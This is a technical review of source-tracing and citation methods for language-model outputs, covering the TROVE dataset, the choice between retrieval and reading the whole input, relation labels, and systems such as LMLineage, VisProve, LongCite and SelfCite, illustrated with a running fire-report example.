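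Longer lists help, but they may have to be very long. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) inserted pairs of related facts into book text and ranked every line by its embedding similarity to a question that required both facts to answer. They designed the question to share few words with the evidence. In a text of a million characters, the list had to include 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, before it reliably contained both facts. Tracing should be somewhat easier, because a finished sentence gives the retriever more to match than a question does.

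A model could also search for the facts behind the target sentence. For t1, it could work out that a duration needs a start and an end, then search separately for "when the alarm came" and "when the fire was under control".

### Judging candidates and checking for omissions

The judge should test the candidates for t1 together, because it would reject both A1 and A2 if it tested them one at a time.

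For simpler cases, the judge does not need to be a large model. *VeriCite* (2025) compares judges that decide whether a statement follows from its passage. On 200 questions, an entailment model led to nearly the same citation quality as DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Results were worse when one general model both wrote the answer and checked it.

If the judge returns text instead of sentence numbers, it may shorten or reword the source, so the program has to match the output to the original. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first looks for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the output or is contained in it, and finally for one that has enough words in common with it. Fewer than 0.1% of returned sentences fail all three tests. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues) chooses the source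 passage that needs the fewest word changes to match the model's output.

To check for omissions, the program can first test whether the selected sources support the whole target sentence. If the judge selected only A2 for t1, they don't, and the program can search again. *LongNovel* (2026) uses a similar check on summaries of novels. A model first compares each piece of the summary with a matching stretch of the book. If the support looks weak, the model compares the piece with the full text before the program can call it a hallucination. *DEER* (2025) describes a step that looks for evidence for uncited claims in research reports, in case the writer merely left out the citation.

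A support check won't find every missing source. If a program has found B1 for "Seven people went to hospital", the claim already has full support, so nothing prompts the program to look for C1.

### How TROVE was built

Zhu and colleagues' dataset contains 720 examples, half in English and half in Chinese, from three existing collections. The examples cover 11 scenarios, including summaries of news, government reports, scientific papers and meetings, and answers based on one, two or three news articles. There are 5,199 target sentences, 4,388 in English and 811 in Chinese. The inputs run to about 32,000 tokens.

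To annotate a target sentence, Zhu and colleagues ran the three retrievers and asked GPT-4o to choose among the candidates. Every word of the target sentence, or a synonym for it, had to appear in the chosen sentences. This rule suits copied and paraphrased text, but GPT-4o could not strictly follow it for t1, because "three and a half hours" appears in neither source.

The annotators then checked GPT-4o's choices against the full documents. In one example, they added two sentences GPT-4o had missed, containing "12,000 books" and "digital reading machine", both closely connected to the target sentence.

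More than one annotator worked on 10% of the examples. Their agreement on the source sentences ranged from 0.60 for English multi-document inputs to 0.74 for Chinese ones, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people). Agreement on whether GPT-4o's choices needed correcting ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. People therefore disagree quite often about what counts as a source, and these annotators might have agreed even less if they had not started from the same GPT-4o proposals.

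### Results with and without retrieval

The retrievers alone find most of the marked sources but return many irrelevant sentences. The table shows macro averages in percent:

| Retriever | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common subsequence | 20 | 63 |
| BM25 | 24 | 79 |
| Dense embeddings | 18 | 70 |
| Returned by at least two retrievers | 34 | 77 |

BM25 alone has slightly higher recall than the combination but lower precision. Its high recall suggests that most target sentences keep many of their sources' words, so sentences like t1 are probably a minority in this dataset.

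Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models with direct prompting and with these candidates. All 11 got a higher overall F1 with retrieval. This score also counts relation labels, so the table lists precision and recall for the source sentences separately. Each cell gives the result for direct prompting, then for retrieval:

| Model | Overall F1 | Source precision | Source recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9 → 49.0 | 59 → 73 | 55 → 55 |
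| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 → 51.2 | 13 → 74 | 13 → 59 |
| Kimi | 31.1 → 46.8 | 40 → 60 | 47 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.0 → 39.8 | 45 → 49 | 57 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.0 → 40.7 | 30 → 55 | 52 → 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 → 31.0 | 5 → 44 | 17 → 38 |

Retrieval mainly helped GPT-4o cite fewer wrong sources. On average, the model found no more of the right ones than it did without retrieval, even though retrieval was added to keep it from overlooking important sentences in long inputs. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-14B show the same pattern.

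Much of the remaining loss comes from the judge, GPT-4o. By the micro average, the candidates include 75% of the marked sources, but GPT-4o's final traces include only 52%. GPT-4o therefore rejected nearly a third of the correct sentences it received, a problem that a better retriever would not fix.

According to the appendix, all the tests used "pass@5", which usually means counting the best of five attempts. If so, a user who runs a model once should expect lower scores.

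### Is retrieval essential?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "retrieval is essential". The results for each type of input make this less convincing:

| Input | Average length in tokens | GPT-4o, overall F1 | GPT-4o, source recall | Gemini 1.5 Pro, overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One English document | 9,074 | 34.0 → 43.5 | 41 → 51 | 10.3 → 48.4 |
| Several English documents | 7,223 | 41.3 → 48.3 | 55 → 58 | 15.8 → 51.3 |
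| One Chinese document | 7,981 | 43.6 → 43.0 | 49 → 44 | 2.9 → 47.0 |
| Several Chinese documents | 903 | 60.8 → 61.1 | 77 → 69 | 9.5 → 58.1 |

The overall scores are simple averages of these four rows, so the Chinese inputs account for half of each score but only 16% of the target sentences. Nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement comes from the English inputs. On the Chinese inputs, retrieval lowered its recall and barely changed its overall score.

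The limit of 15 candidates is one likely reason for the drop in recall. Target sentences from single Chinese documents have about seven marked sources on average, so some probably have more than 15, and the retrievers can't return them all. When the input has several short Chinese documents, GPT-4o can easily read everything, so retrieval mostly adds a risk of missing a source.

A limited context window can't explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 9.6, because the model could read about a million tokens at once, far more than the longest input. It scored only 9.5 even on the short Chinese inputs, which average 903 tokens and 21 sentences. Retrieval can't narrow such a small search much, yet it raised the score to 58.1. The model may have had trouble with the sentence numbering or the answer format. For example, it would score very low if it found the right sentences but returned numbers that were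 off by one. Zhu and colleagues do not report checking for this, so the large improvement may come mostly from giving Gemini a short, clearly numbered list.

The annotation may also favour retrieval, because the same three retrievers chose the candidates that GPT-4o and the annotators saw first. The annotators did look further, since about a quarter of the marked sources are not among the candidates. But they had about six minutes per target sentence on average, and the English documents average 637 sentences each, so they probably missed some sources that the retrievers had also missed. A model that found one of these by reading the whole document would lose precision for a correct answer. Annotating a sample without showing any candidates could measure this bias.

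The dataset can't show how well a tracer handles unsupported sentences either, because it has no known hallucinations. If the fire report also included the invented sentence "The owner apologized," the retrievers would still return the most similar sentences, and the judge would have to reject them all. A tracer that always picks the best candidate would do well on this dataset but attach a false source to every invented sentence. A test can easily include such cases. In one task that Amar and colleagues use, the right answer is an empty list for 37% of the medical claims.

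### Long inputs and windows

With direct prompting, scores fall as the source gets longer. At 32,000 tokens, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still gave passable results. Retrieval makes length matter less, because the judge receives a similar number of candidates from a short document and a long one. But a longer document contains more sentences that look relevant and can displace the right one from the candidates.

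When an input exceeded a model's limit, Zhu and colleagues split it into consecutive windows, traced the target text to each window separately, and merged the results. Splitting can separate facts that belong together. If A1 is at the end of one window and A2 is in the next, the model never processes both times together and may not identify either sentence as a source of t1. Overlapping windows help only when the two sentences are close together. Zhu and colleagues did not run the same model with and without splitting, so their results don't show how much splitting harms tracing.

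Amar and colleagues made a similar comparison with nine models on four multi-document tasks, giving the models either all the documents together or one at a time. Giving them one at a time helped a lot with selecting every sentence about a topic or all the important facts. It made almost no difference to finding evidence for medical claims, and slightly worsened results for finding the phrases that support a given statement, the task closest to tracing.

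Amar and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text the model has to return. A model given many documents tends to stop before it has selected enough, and a separate request for each document makes it select something from every one. If they are right, splitting the request should help with a sentence that condenses ten pages but make little difference for one with two sources.

Splitting can also save work when the text to trace is short and the source is a book. *Attention Flows* (2026) matched sentences in Wikipedia summaries of four novels with the chapters they describe. A model received the whole summary and one chapter, and returned the numbers of the summary sentences about that chapter, so it read each chapter only once, however many sentences the summary contained. All 11 models did far better than baselines that matched by word frequencies or embeddings. However, the baselines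 could pick only one chapter per sentence, while the human annotators could mark several.

### What newer models can do

The models in Zhu and colleagues' test date from 2024 or earlier. In most of the more recent tests on similar tasks, models did better when given the whole input.

The closest work is by He and colleagues, who took claims in research articles that cite another paper and looked for the sentences in that paper that bear on each claim. They compared retrieving sentences with BM25 and reranking them with a small model against having GPT-5-mini read every sentence of the paper. They also tried first rewriting each claim as a single sentence that has the cited study as its subject, keeps every point the citation is meant to support, and drops the rest.

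| Method | Query | Sentences returned | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and reranking | Original claim | 25 | 38% | 17% |
| BM25 and reranking | Rewritten claim | 25 | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini reads the paper | Original claim | Up to 10 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini reads the paper | Rewritten claim | Up to 10 | 64% | 62% |

The F1 scores exaggerate the difference between BM25 and GPT-5-mini. BM25 always returns 25 sentences, but annotators marked only about seven per claim, so its precision is bound to be low. Recall is the fairer comparison. GPT-5-mini found more of the marked evidence than BM25 while returning fewer sentences, though it still missed more than a third. A judge could remove irrelevant sentences from the BM25 list, but it couldn't raise recall above 45%.

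Reading the whole paper cost about one US cent per claim, several times as much as the other steps combined. That is trivial for a ten-sentence report, but a publisher checking 10,000 citations would pay about $100.

The tests by Banerjee and colleagues include stronger models, but they cover the related task of citing lines while answering a question. For news questions that need two to four facts from different articles, the retriever's top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Average recall can therefore be high even when few traces are complete. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with these ten passages and 86% with a long input that included every necessary article. This comparison favours the long input, because retrieval had to search all 609 articles in the collection.

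A fairer comparison gives both approaches the same 11 research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 when it read all the papers and 0.57 with the better of two retrieval methods, and GPT-5 scored 0.61 and 0.55. All five models did better with the full papers. However, the comparison had only 38 answerable questions, and each retrieval method supplied only three paragraphs. Adding the papers' titles and abstracts to the retrieved paragraphs helped four of the five models, probably because the questions referred to a paper by its author or part of its title. A tracer should likewise keep the document name and date with each candidate sentence.

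The same researchers also tested whether models cite both facts behind an answer, in texts of up to a million characters. GPT-4o cited the main fact 71% of the time and the second 21%. GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash cited both in nearly every case. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also newer than GPT-4o, cited them only 65% and 21% of the time. A developer should test a model on sentences with two sources, like t1, instead of assuming a recent model can trace them.

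Smaller models may benefit from full inputs too. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered questions slightly better from the full text than from passages found by word matching, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

For a strong current model, a reasonable default is to read the whole input when it fits, then use retrieval to look for anything the model missed. When the input doesn't fit, retrieval is necessary, but the candidate list should be long and include sentences that only one retriever finds.

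### Tracing what an agent writes

The input to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can include the user's request, standing instructions, web pages, tool results and notes saved from earlier sessions, as well as documents. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces each sentence an agent writes to one of these inputs. The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't call the agent's model again.

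The system first looks for the best window, or stretch of words, in each input document:

1. It turns every word in the output sentence and the document into a vector and compares all the pairs.
2. It searches the document for the window $w$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\max_{u \in w}\cos(t,u)\right) \times \sqrt{\text{length of } w}$$

3. It compares the whole output sentence with the best window from each document, using sentence embeddings.
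4. It names the document with the most similar window as the source.
5. It uses the similarity as its confidence in that source and assigns the rest to the model's own knowledge.

The bracketed part of the formula finds the most similar word in the window for each word $t$ of the output sentence $s$, then averages these similarities. As printed, the formula would normally give the whole document the highest score, because adding words to a window can't lower the average and raises the square root. The system must limit the window in some other way, and the paper's estimate of the computation required does assume windows about as long as the output sentence.

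Hou and colleagues compared this method with matching each output sentence against every input sentence. They used ten Chinese questions, with web pages as input, and answers from three models. Accuracy here means choosing correctly between the user's prompt, the web and the model's own knowledge:

| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy, windows | Accuracy, every sentence | Time, windows | Time, every sentence |
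|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 41% | 12 s | 206 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 51% | 12 s | 209 s |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 66% | 57% | 15 s | 355 s |

Comparing the output with every sentence favours long documents. A web page in this test has 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while a prompt has two or three. Suppose each unrelated web sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking more similar to the output than the true source in the prompt. With 3,000 independent sentences, the chance that at least one looks more similar is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. Taking one window from each document reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a long page still has more windows to choose from.

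Hou and colleagues also report that word matching fails on paraphrased text. For nearly all of the 71 sentences in their original set of answers, scores on two word-based measures fell far below the thresholds used to detect plagiarism or duplicates. This is compatible with BM25's recall of 79% in Zhu and colleagues' test, because a plagiarism threshold requires two passages to be very similar, whereas a retriever only has to rank the right sentence among its top ten.

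The accuracy figures don't show whether the system found the right sentence, or even the right web page. Annotators, with help from a language model, labeled only the 71 sentences, which a fourth model had written. Hou and colleagues then used those labels to score the other three models' answers, without explaining how they matched the labeled sentences to the different ones in those answers. In longer sessions assembled from the same questions, accuracy for GPT-4o mini was 55–63%, compared with 79% on single questions. Accuracy didn't fall further as the sessions grew from 3 to 40 turns, and tracing took one to two seconds per turn.

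The confidence scores are also unreliable. In one published example, the system attributes 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge, but heavy paraphrasing alone can lower similarity. For the exact type of source, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 45 percentage points on average.

The system names only one document, so it can't fully trace t2, which draws on both the hospital statement and the news article. It also tends to credit the question that led to a source instead of the source itself, because an answer often repeats the question's words. Hou and colleagues tested the system on ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway, where it was supposed to identify the web page the agent had stopped using. In seven sessions, it had credited the user's question instead of the web page from the start, so it identified the unused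 page in only three. It never marked a page as unused while the agent was still using it.

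## Labelling how a sentence was made from its sources

Once a system has found the source sentences, it can add a relation label to each link. The labels are meant to help because each kind of link needs a different check. A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same string. To check a compression, a reader looks for anything the shorter version dropped or distorted. To check an inference, the reader has to redo the reasoning, including any assumptions the sources don't state.

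| Link in the fire report | Label | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| t1 to A1 and A2 | Inference | Subtract 02:14 from 05:44, and ask whether both times belong to one night |
| "Seven people went to hospital" (t2) to B1 and C1 | Compression | The number matches, but the smoke inhalation (B1) and "the hospital said" (C1) are missing |
| "Five were still there on Monday night" (t2) to B1 and B2 | Inference | Subtract two from seven, and ask whether anyone died, moved or left later on Monday |
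| t3 to C2 | Quotation | The words match, but "Ana Ruiz said" is missing |

None of these links needs the label "other". If the report had included the claim that nobody went home on Monday, the link from that claim to B2 would be labelled "other", because B2 contradicts it.

The string check accepts t3 although t3 is faulty. A program that checks quotations should therefore also look at the rest of the source sentence and warn the reader if the copy leaves out words such as "said", "not" or "if".

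### Competing definitions

Two datasets with these labels define them differently: TROVE, by Zhu and colleagues, and ReFInE, which Wei and colleagues built to train GenProve. TROVE also has two sets of definitions, one in the article and one in the manual for its annotators:

| Label | TROVE article | TROVE manual | ReFInE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Full or partial copy | Copy, paraphrase or reordering of one sentence | Copy or close paraphrase |
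| Compression | Paraphrase or summary | Summary, or a fusion of several sentences | Summary or paraphrase of information in one or more sentences |
| Inference | Logical conclusion | Expansion, generalization or specification | Logically supported conclusion |
| Other | Contradiction, negation and anything else | Negation, contradiction, distortion or rebuttal | No such label |

The TROVE article and the manual conflict mainly over paraphrase. C1 says seven people "were taken to hospital", and t2 says they "went to hospital". This is compression according to the article but quotation according to the manual. But an example in the article follows the manual. The source says two patients "had to have the uterus removed because of complications", the target says two "had their uterus removed due to complications", and the label is quotation.

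Zhu and colleagues gave the models they tested yet another version. Their prompt allows "slight modifications" in a quotation and doesn't mention paraphrase under any label. A model could therefore lose credit for labelling a paraphrase as compression, even though the article does the same.

ReFInE has a similar inconsistency. Its definition of quotation includes close paraphrase, but Wei and colleagues told the experts who checked the labels to allow only minor grammatical changes, such as a different tense or word order. The two datasets can also label copied text differently. In one ReFInE example, a sentence about a television series combines the renewal date from one source sentence with the premiere date from another. Both links are labelled quotation, whereas the TROVE manual classifies such a fusion as compression.

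Inference is just as hard to define. The TROVE manual counts a target sentence as an inference if it is less specific than its source, so "Several people went to hospital" would qualify, although it takes no real reasoning. The manual also counts a sentence that adds details, so "Seven residents went to hospital" could be an inference from B1, although no document describes the patients as residents. Elsewhere, the manual requires the sources to cover every element of the target sentence, which is hard to reconcile with adding details. ReFInE's experts had to reject any inference that the sources did not imply.

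*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) offers a simpler division. An explicit entailment follows from the wording and grammar of a text, including synonyms, paraphrases and what its pronouns refer to. An implied entailment needs a further mental step, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the world. Under this division, all of t2's first half is explicit and t1 is implied, and labellers don't have to decide whether a paraphrase is a quotation. The labels also show whether there is any reasoning to redo, which is what a reader most needs to know. The same paper found that most datasets for entailment models contain a disproportionate share of explicit cases. Models trained on them may therefore be least reliable on sentences like t1.

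### What is lost without "other"

Wei and colleagues drop "other" because the label is very rare and covers such different cases that a model can't learn a clear meaning for it. Both reasons make sense when the aim is to train a model to write well-supported answers.

However, the label's rarity in TROVE is weak evidence of how often models write such sentences, because TROVE's target texts contain no known hallucinations. ReFInE has no contradictions because its experts removed answers that contradicted the documents, so a model trained on ReFInE has no correctly labelled contradictions to learn from.

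Suppose such a model writes that nobody went home on Monday. If it cites B2 with a label that implies support, the reader may trust a false sentence. If it cites nothing, the sentence looks like any other that lacks a source, although B2 refutes it.

The TROVE manual's definition of "other" includes distortion, so it might also have covered t3. An annotator could call t3 a quotation because the words match, or a distortion because it presents a resident's remark as fact. Replacing "other" with a narrower label such as "contradicts or distorts" would answer the objection that "other" is vague and still warn the reader.

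### How well people and models apply the labels

TROVE's annotators agreed less about labels than about sources. Their Fleiss' kappa for each type of input was:

| Input | Sources | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One English document | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Several English documents | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| One Chinese document | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Several Chinese documents | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Zhu and colleagues also published GPT-4o's confusion matrices, which count how often the model gave each label to links of each true type. The matrices cover only links whose source GPT-4o found, roughly half of the links the annotators marked. There are 4,831 such links with direct prompting and 4,987 with retrieval.

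With retrieval, GPT-4o correctly labelled 299 of 672 inferences and called 311 of them compression. Zhu and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps with inference but makes some other confusions worse. As evidence, they point out that the number of quotations labelled as compression rose from 401 to 533. But retrieval also changed how many links of each type GPT-4o found, so rates are a better comparison than counts:

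| True label | GPT-4o's label | Direct prompting | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Quotation | 1,131 of 1,579 (72%) | 1,042 of 1,690 (62%) |
| Quotation | Compression | 401 of 1,579 (25%) | 533 of 1,690 (32%) |
| Compression | Compression | 1,629 of 2,584 (63%) | 1,600 of 2,597 (62%) |
| Compression | Inference | 331 of 2,584 (13%) | 562 of 2,597 (22%) |
| Inference | Inference | 168 of 649 (26%) | 299 of 672 (44%) |
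| Inference | Compression | 385 of 649 (59%) | 311 of 672 (46%) |

The rates support the conclusion. If the error rate for quotations had stayed the same, the extra links would have raised the count from 401 to only about 429. GPT-4o also mislabelled compression as inference more often, a change that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss.

With retrieval, GPT-4o found more of the real inferences, but it also mislabelled more sentences as "inference". It used the label 979 times, compared with 541 times with direct prompting, and was right about 31% of the time in both cases. Accuracy over all four labels barely changed, from 60.6% with direct prompting to 59.1% with retrieval. Always answering "compression" would have scored 53% and 52%, respectively.

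Zhu and colleagues suggest that additional context sometimes leads models to read too much into a simple quotation. This explanation is odd because a model choosing from at most 15 candidates has less context than one reading whole documents. They also write that models use "compression" too often, but GPT-4o used it slightly less often than the annotators in both tests. With retrieval, it overused "inference" instead.

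The two matrices cover different links, so the sentences that only retrieval found may have been harder to label. Comparing the links that GPT-4o found both ways would settle this. The unclear treatment of paraphrase may also account for some of the quotations that GPT-4o labelled as compression.

Larger models were not consistently better at labelling the sources they had correctly found. Dividing each model's precision for sources and labels together by its precision for sources alone gives the approximate share of correct sources that also had the right label. With retrieval, this share is 62% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% for GPT-4o, 52% for DeepSeek-V3 and 51% for Llama 3 8B, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. In the Qwen2.5 family, though, the share rises from 31% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 52% for the 14-billion one.

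### Labels for charts, tables and agents' tools

*VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three labels to scientific papers. The system receives a question and images of all the pages. It has to write an answer and list the regions that support it, giving the page, section heading, bounding rectangle and label for each. Reading a value from a table cell counts as quotation, and interpreting the trend in a chart counts as inference.

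The instructions for assigning labels resolve some cases that TROVE and ReFInE leave unclear. If a conclusion requires several regions, each region is labelled as inference. Combining stated facts without drawing a new conclusion is compression. A region that contributes in more than one way normally gets only the first label that applies, in the order inference, compression, quotation. In the fire report, B1 supports both halves of t2, so under this rule it would be labelled only as inference, and the label wouldn't show that B1 also gives the number seven directly.

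The dataset, ReViE, has 3,941 questions about 1,612 papers, with 8,523 marked regions. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, and people reviewed them. Quotation accounts for 77% of the regions, inference for 20% and compression for 3%, whereas compression accounts for more than half of the TROVE links that GPT-4o found. The difference is partly because short answers need less condensing than summaries, and partly because ReViE counts minor rewording as quotation.

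VisProve starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. After ordinary training on the dataset, the researchers freeze this model and add two components, which work as follows each time the model writes a token:

1. The first component estimates which page and rectangle contain the relevant evidence, and summarizes what is there as a vector $s$.
2. The second component uses $s$ to estimate the probability of each label, and turns these probabilities into another vector, $e$.
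3. The system uses both vectors to adjust the model's internal state $h$ before the model chooses the token:

$$h' = h + g\,\lambda\,W(s + e)$$

Here $W$ converts the vectors to the size of $h$, $\lambda$ limits the adjustment to 3% of the length of $h$, and $g$, a number between 0 and 1, can shrink it further. The model still writes the final label as ordinary text.

The strictest score, Typed-F1, gives credit only when a predicted region and a marked one agree on page, section and label:

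$$\text{Typed-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{total overlap of matching regions}}{\text{number predicted} + \text{number marked}}$$

The overlap of two rectangles is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. On 409 test questions, the scores out of 100 were:

| System | Page F1 | Section F1 | Typed-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73.8 | 32.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary training | 75.0 | 46.0 | 3.5 |
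| With feedback on location only | 75.2 | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| With feedback on labels only | 74.7 | 48.6 | 4.1 |
| VisProve | 75.7 | 53.2 | 5.5 |

A Typed-F1 of 5.5 is very low, mostly because of misplaced rectangles rather than wrong labels. On questions for which VisProve named exactly the right pages, its score for overlapping rectangles was 9.7 when labels were ignored and 9.2 when they had to match. In one case, the system answered a question about a chart correctly but drew the rectangle over nearby text.

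These scores are also weak evidence of how well VisProve recognizes inferences. A system that always answered "quotation" would label about three quarters of the regions correctly, and Wei and colleagues don't give separate scores for the three labels.

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels for sentences that an AI agent bases on the results of its tools, such as a calculator or a text-recognition program. A verifier checks that the agent made the cited tool call, that the cited evidence is genuine, and that the declared relation supports the sentence. The third check is the most useful addition, because a citation can point to real evidence but give the wrong relation between that evidence and the sentence. TRACER's provenance F1 is 90.5%. This isn't comparable with VisProve's score, because the agent only has to name a tool call and its evidence, and many of the tool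 results are text. A model also wrote the reference traces, which were then filtered by automatic checks.

### Whether labels help readers

No study seems to have tested whether relation labels help readers catch errors. For GenProve, three experts rated the sources and labels in 200 test cases on a scale from 0 to 5, but these ratings measure only whether the labels are right. The reviewers of VisProve's answers saw neither the evidence nor the labels.

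*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) comes closer. It timed people as they decided whether the citations covered each sentence of a response, using responses that ranged from quoted to freely rewritten. But it compared kinds of text, whereas a test of labels would have to show people the same text with and without labels.

Labels could also do harm. Wei and colleagues warn that detailed provenance may make readers trust an answer too much. Highlights had a similar effect in the *HoT* experiment, where readers worked faster but caught fewer wrong answers. With retrieval, GPT-4o failed to label 373 of the 672 inferences in TROVE as such. A reader who redid the reasoning only for sentences labelled "inference" would have skipped more than half of the inferences.

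A useful experiment would give one group of readers traces with labels and another group the same traces without them. It would include false sentences and wrong labels, and count the errors each group caught. Until there is such evidence, a cautious design would have a program confirm quotations by matching strings, and present the labels "compression" and "inference" as a model's guesses.

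## Having the model record its sources as it writes

A program that traces a finished text has to work backwards from the words. Alternatively, the system that writes the text can record its sources as it goes. There are four main designs, and for t1, "It took three and a half hours to control the fire", they would produce these records:

| Design | Record for t1 |
|---|---|
| Cite by number | t1 followed by "[1–2]", the numbers of A1 and A2 |
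| Choose the sources first | A1 and A2, grouped before t1 exists |
| Train on labelled links | (A, 1, inference), (A, 2, inference) |
| Quote word for word | "The alarm came at 02:14"; "under control at 05:44" |

Only the second design has the model choose its sources before it writes a sentence. In the other three, the model writes the sentence first and can still pick a source when it records one afterward.

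### Citing sentences by number

LongCite, the 2024 system by Zhang and colleagues, works like this:

1. A program splits the input into sentences and puts a number before each one.
2. The model reads the whole numbered input and the question.
3. It writes a statement, then the numbers of the sentences that support it, then the next statement. A citation can be one number or a range.
4. A program looks up the numbers and shows the reader the sentences.

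Since the program supplies the source text, the model can't misquote it. But the model can give the wrong number or leave out the citation. The method needs no retrieval, so the model can cite any sentence of the input.

Asking for citations this way made most models' answers worse. GPT-4o's answers scored 78.2 out of 100 for correctness without citations and 69.4 with them. On summaries of government reports, its score fell from 61.3 to 46.0. Claude 3 Sonnet lost less than a point on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between this task and the models' earlier training.

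They therefore trained two smaller models to cite. To make the training data, a language model wrote a question and an answer about a long text. A program used the answer to retrieve 128-token chunks, and the language model attached the relevant chunks to each statement, then picked the supporting sentences within each chunk. A filter removed examples with too few citations, which left 44,600 examples with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Because the citations were added after the answers were written, they teach a model which sentences support a statement, but not which ones led to it.

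LongCite-8B, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, reached a citation F1 of 72.0 on LongBench-Cite. The ordinary instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7, and Claude 3 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models, scored 67.2. LongCite-8B's answers scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a model trained on the same questions and answers without the citations. Training seems to have removed the loss of correctness caused by citing, although GPT-4o without citations still gave better answers than either trained model.

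In *L-CiteEval*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 2,080 examples with inputs of up to 48,000 tokens. When an input was too short, they padded it with documents that shared few names with the question and its source. The models cited numbered chunks of 128 or 256 tokens, and a small entailment model judged the citations.

GPT-4o's citation F1 on single-document questions was 33.5 in this test and 80.6 in LongBench-Cite. The two tests use different questions and citation units, and GPT-4o was also the judge in LongBench-Cite, so neither score alone is good evidence of how well GPT-4o cites sources.

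L-CiteEval's comparison between models is more informative. Open models answered nearly as well as closed models but cited much less accurately. Tang and colleagues infer that open models tend to answer from what they learned in training instead of from the input. The scores alone don't establish this, because a model could take its answer from chunk 14 but cite chunk 15 by mistake. Retrieving passages first improved the open models' citations a lot and made their answers slightly worse. A shorter numbered list may be easier to cite from, as it seems to have been for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

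### Rewarding citations that change the probability

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved LongCite-8B without any human labels for the citations. Their method uses the probability that the model gives to its own statement. Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the whole input and $E$ the cited sentences. Removing a necessary citation should make the statement less likely:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

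Keeping only a sufficient citation should leave the statement about as likely as before:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is the sum of the two, in which the term for the whole input cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

With some invented probabilities, the fire report shows how the reward behaves:

| Statement | Cited | Probability from cited text only | Probability from the rest | Reward |
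|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| t1 | A1, A2 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.3 |
| t1 | All six sentences | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.3 |
| "Seven people went to hospital" | B1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| "Seven people went to hospital" | B1, C1 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.6 |
| t3 | C2 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.3 |

A2 receives no reward for t1 because the duration needs both times. B1 receives almost no reward for the number of patients because C1 still contains that number. The reward therefore favours citing all the equivalent evidence, which ALCE's precision metric can penalize.

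The table also shows two weaknesses. Citing C2 for t3 gets a high reward, although C2 doesn't support t3 as a statement of fact. And citing the whole input gets the same reward as citing only A1 and A2, because adding irrelevant sentences doesn't lower the reward.

Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, the model writes ten candidate citations for each statement, of which about five are distinct on average, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. To limit padding, the program rejects a candidate with more than 384 tokens of cited text unless that text is a single sentence. In the second, they train the model on pairs of answers that differ only in their citations, so that it learns to write the better citations directly.

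| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, as they reproduced it | 73.8 | 84 |
| Choosing among candidates | 77.5 | 93 |
| Training on pairs | 77.9 | 106 |
| Both | 79.1 | 95 |

GPT-4o judged these citations, while the reward came from the 8-billion-parameter model's own probabilities, so the gain doesn't come from using the same measure for the reward and the evaluation. Rewarding citations to sentences the model used also raised its score for citing sentences that support what it wrote, which suggests that these are often the same sentences for ordinary questions. Training on pairs barely changed the correctness of the answers (69.6 before, 69.8 after).

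The better citation in each training pair tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. The researchers countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the worse citation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, F1 was 71.5 with this correction. Without it, F1 was 60.5 and citations averaged 153 tokens. The problem returned when the researchers used 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000, with F1 falling to 64.4 and citations growing to 195 tokens.

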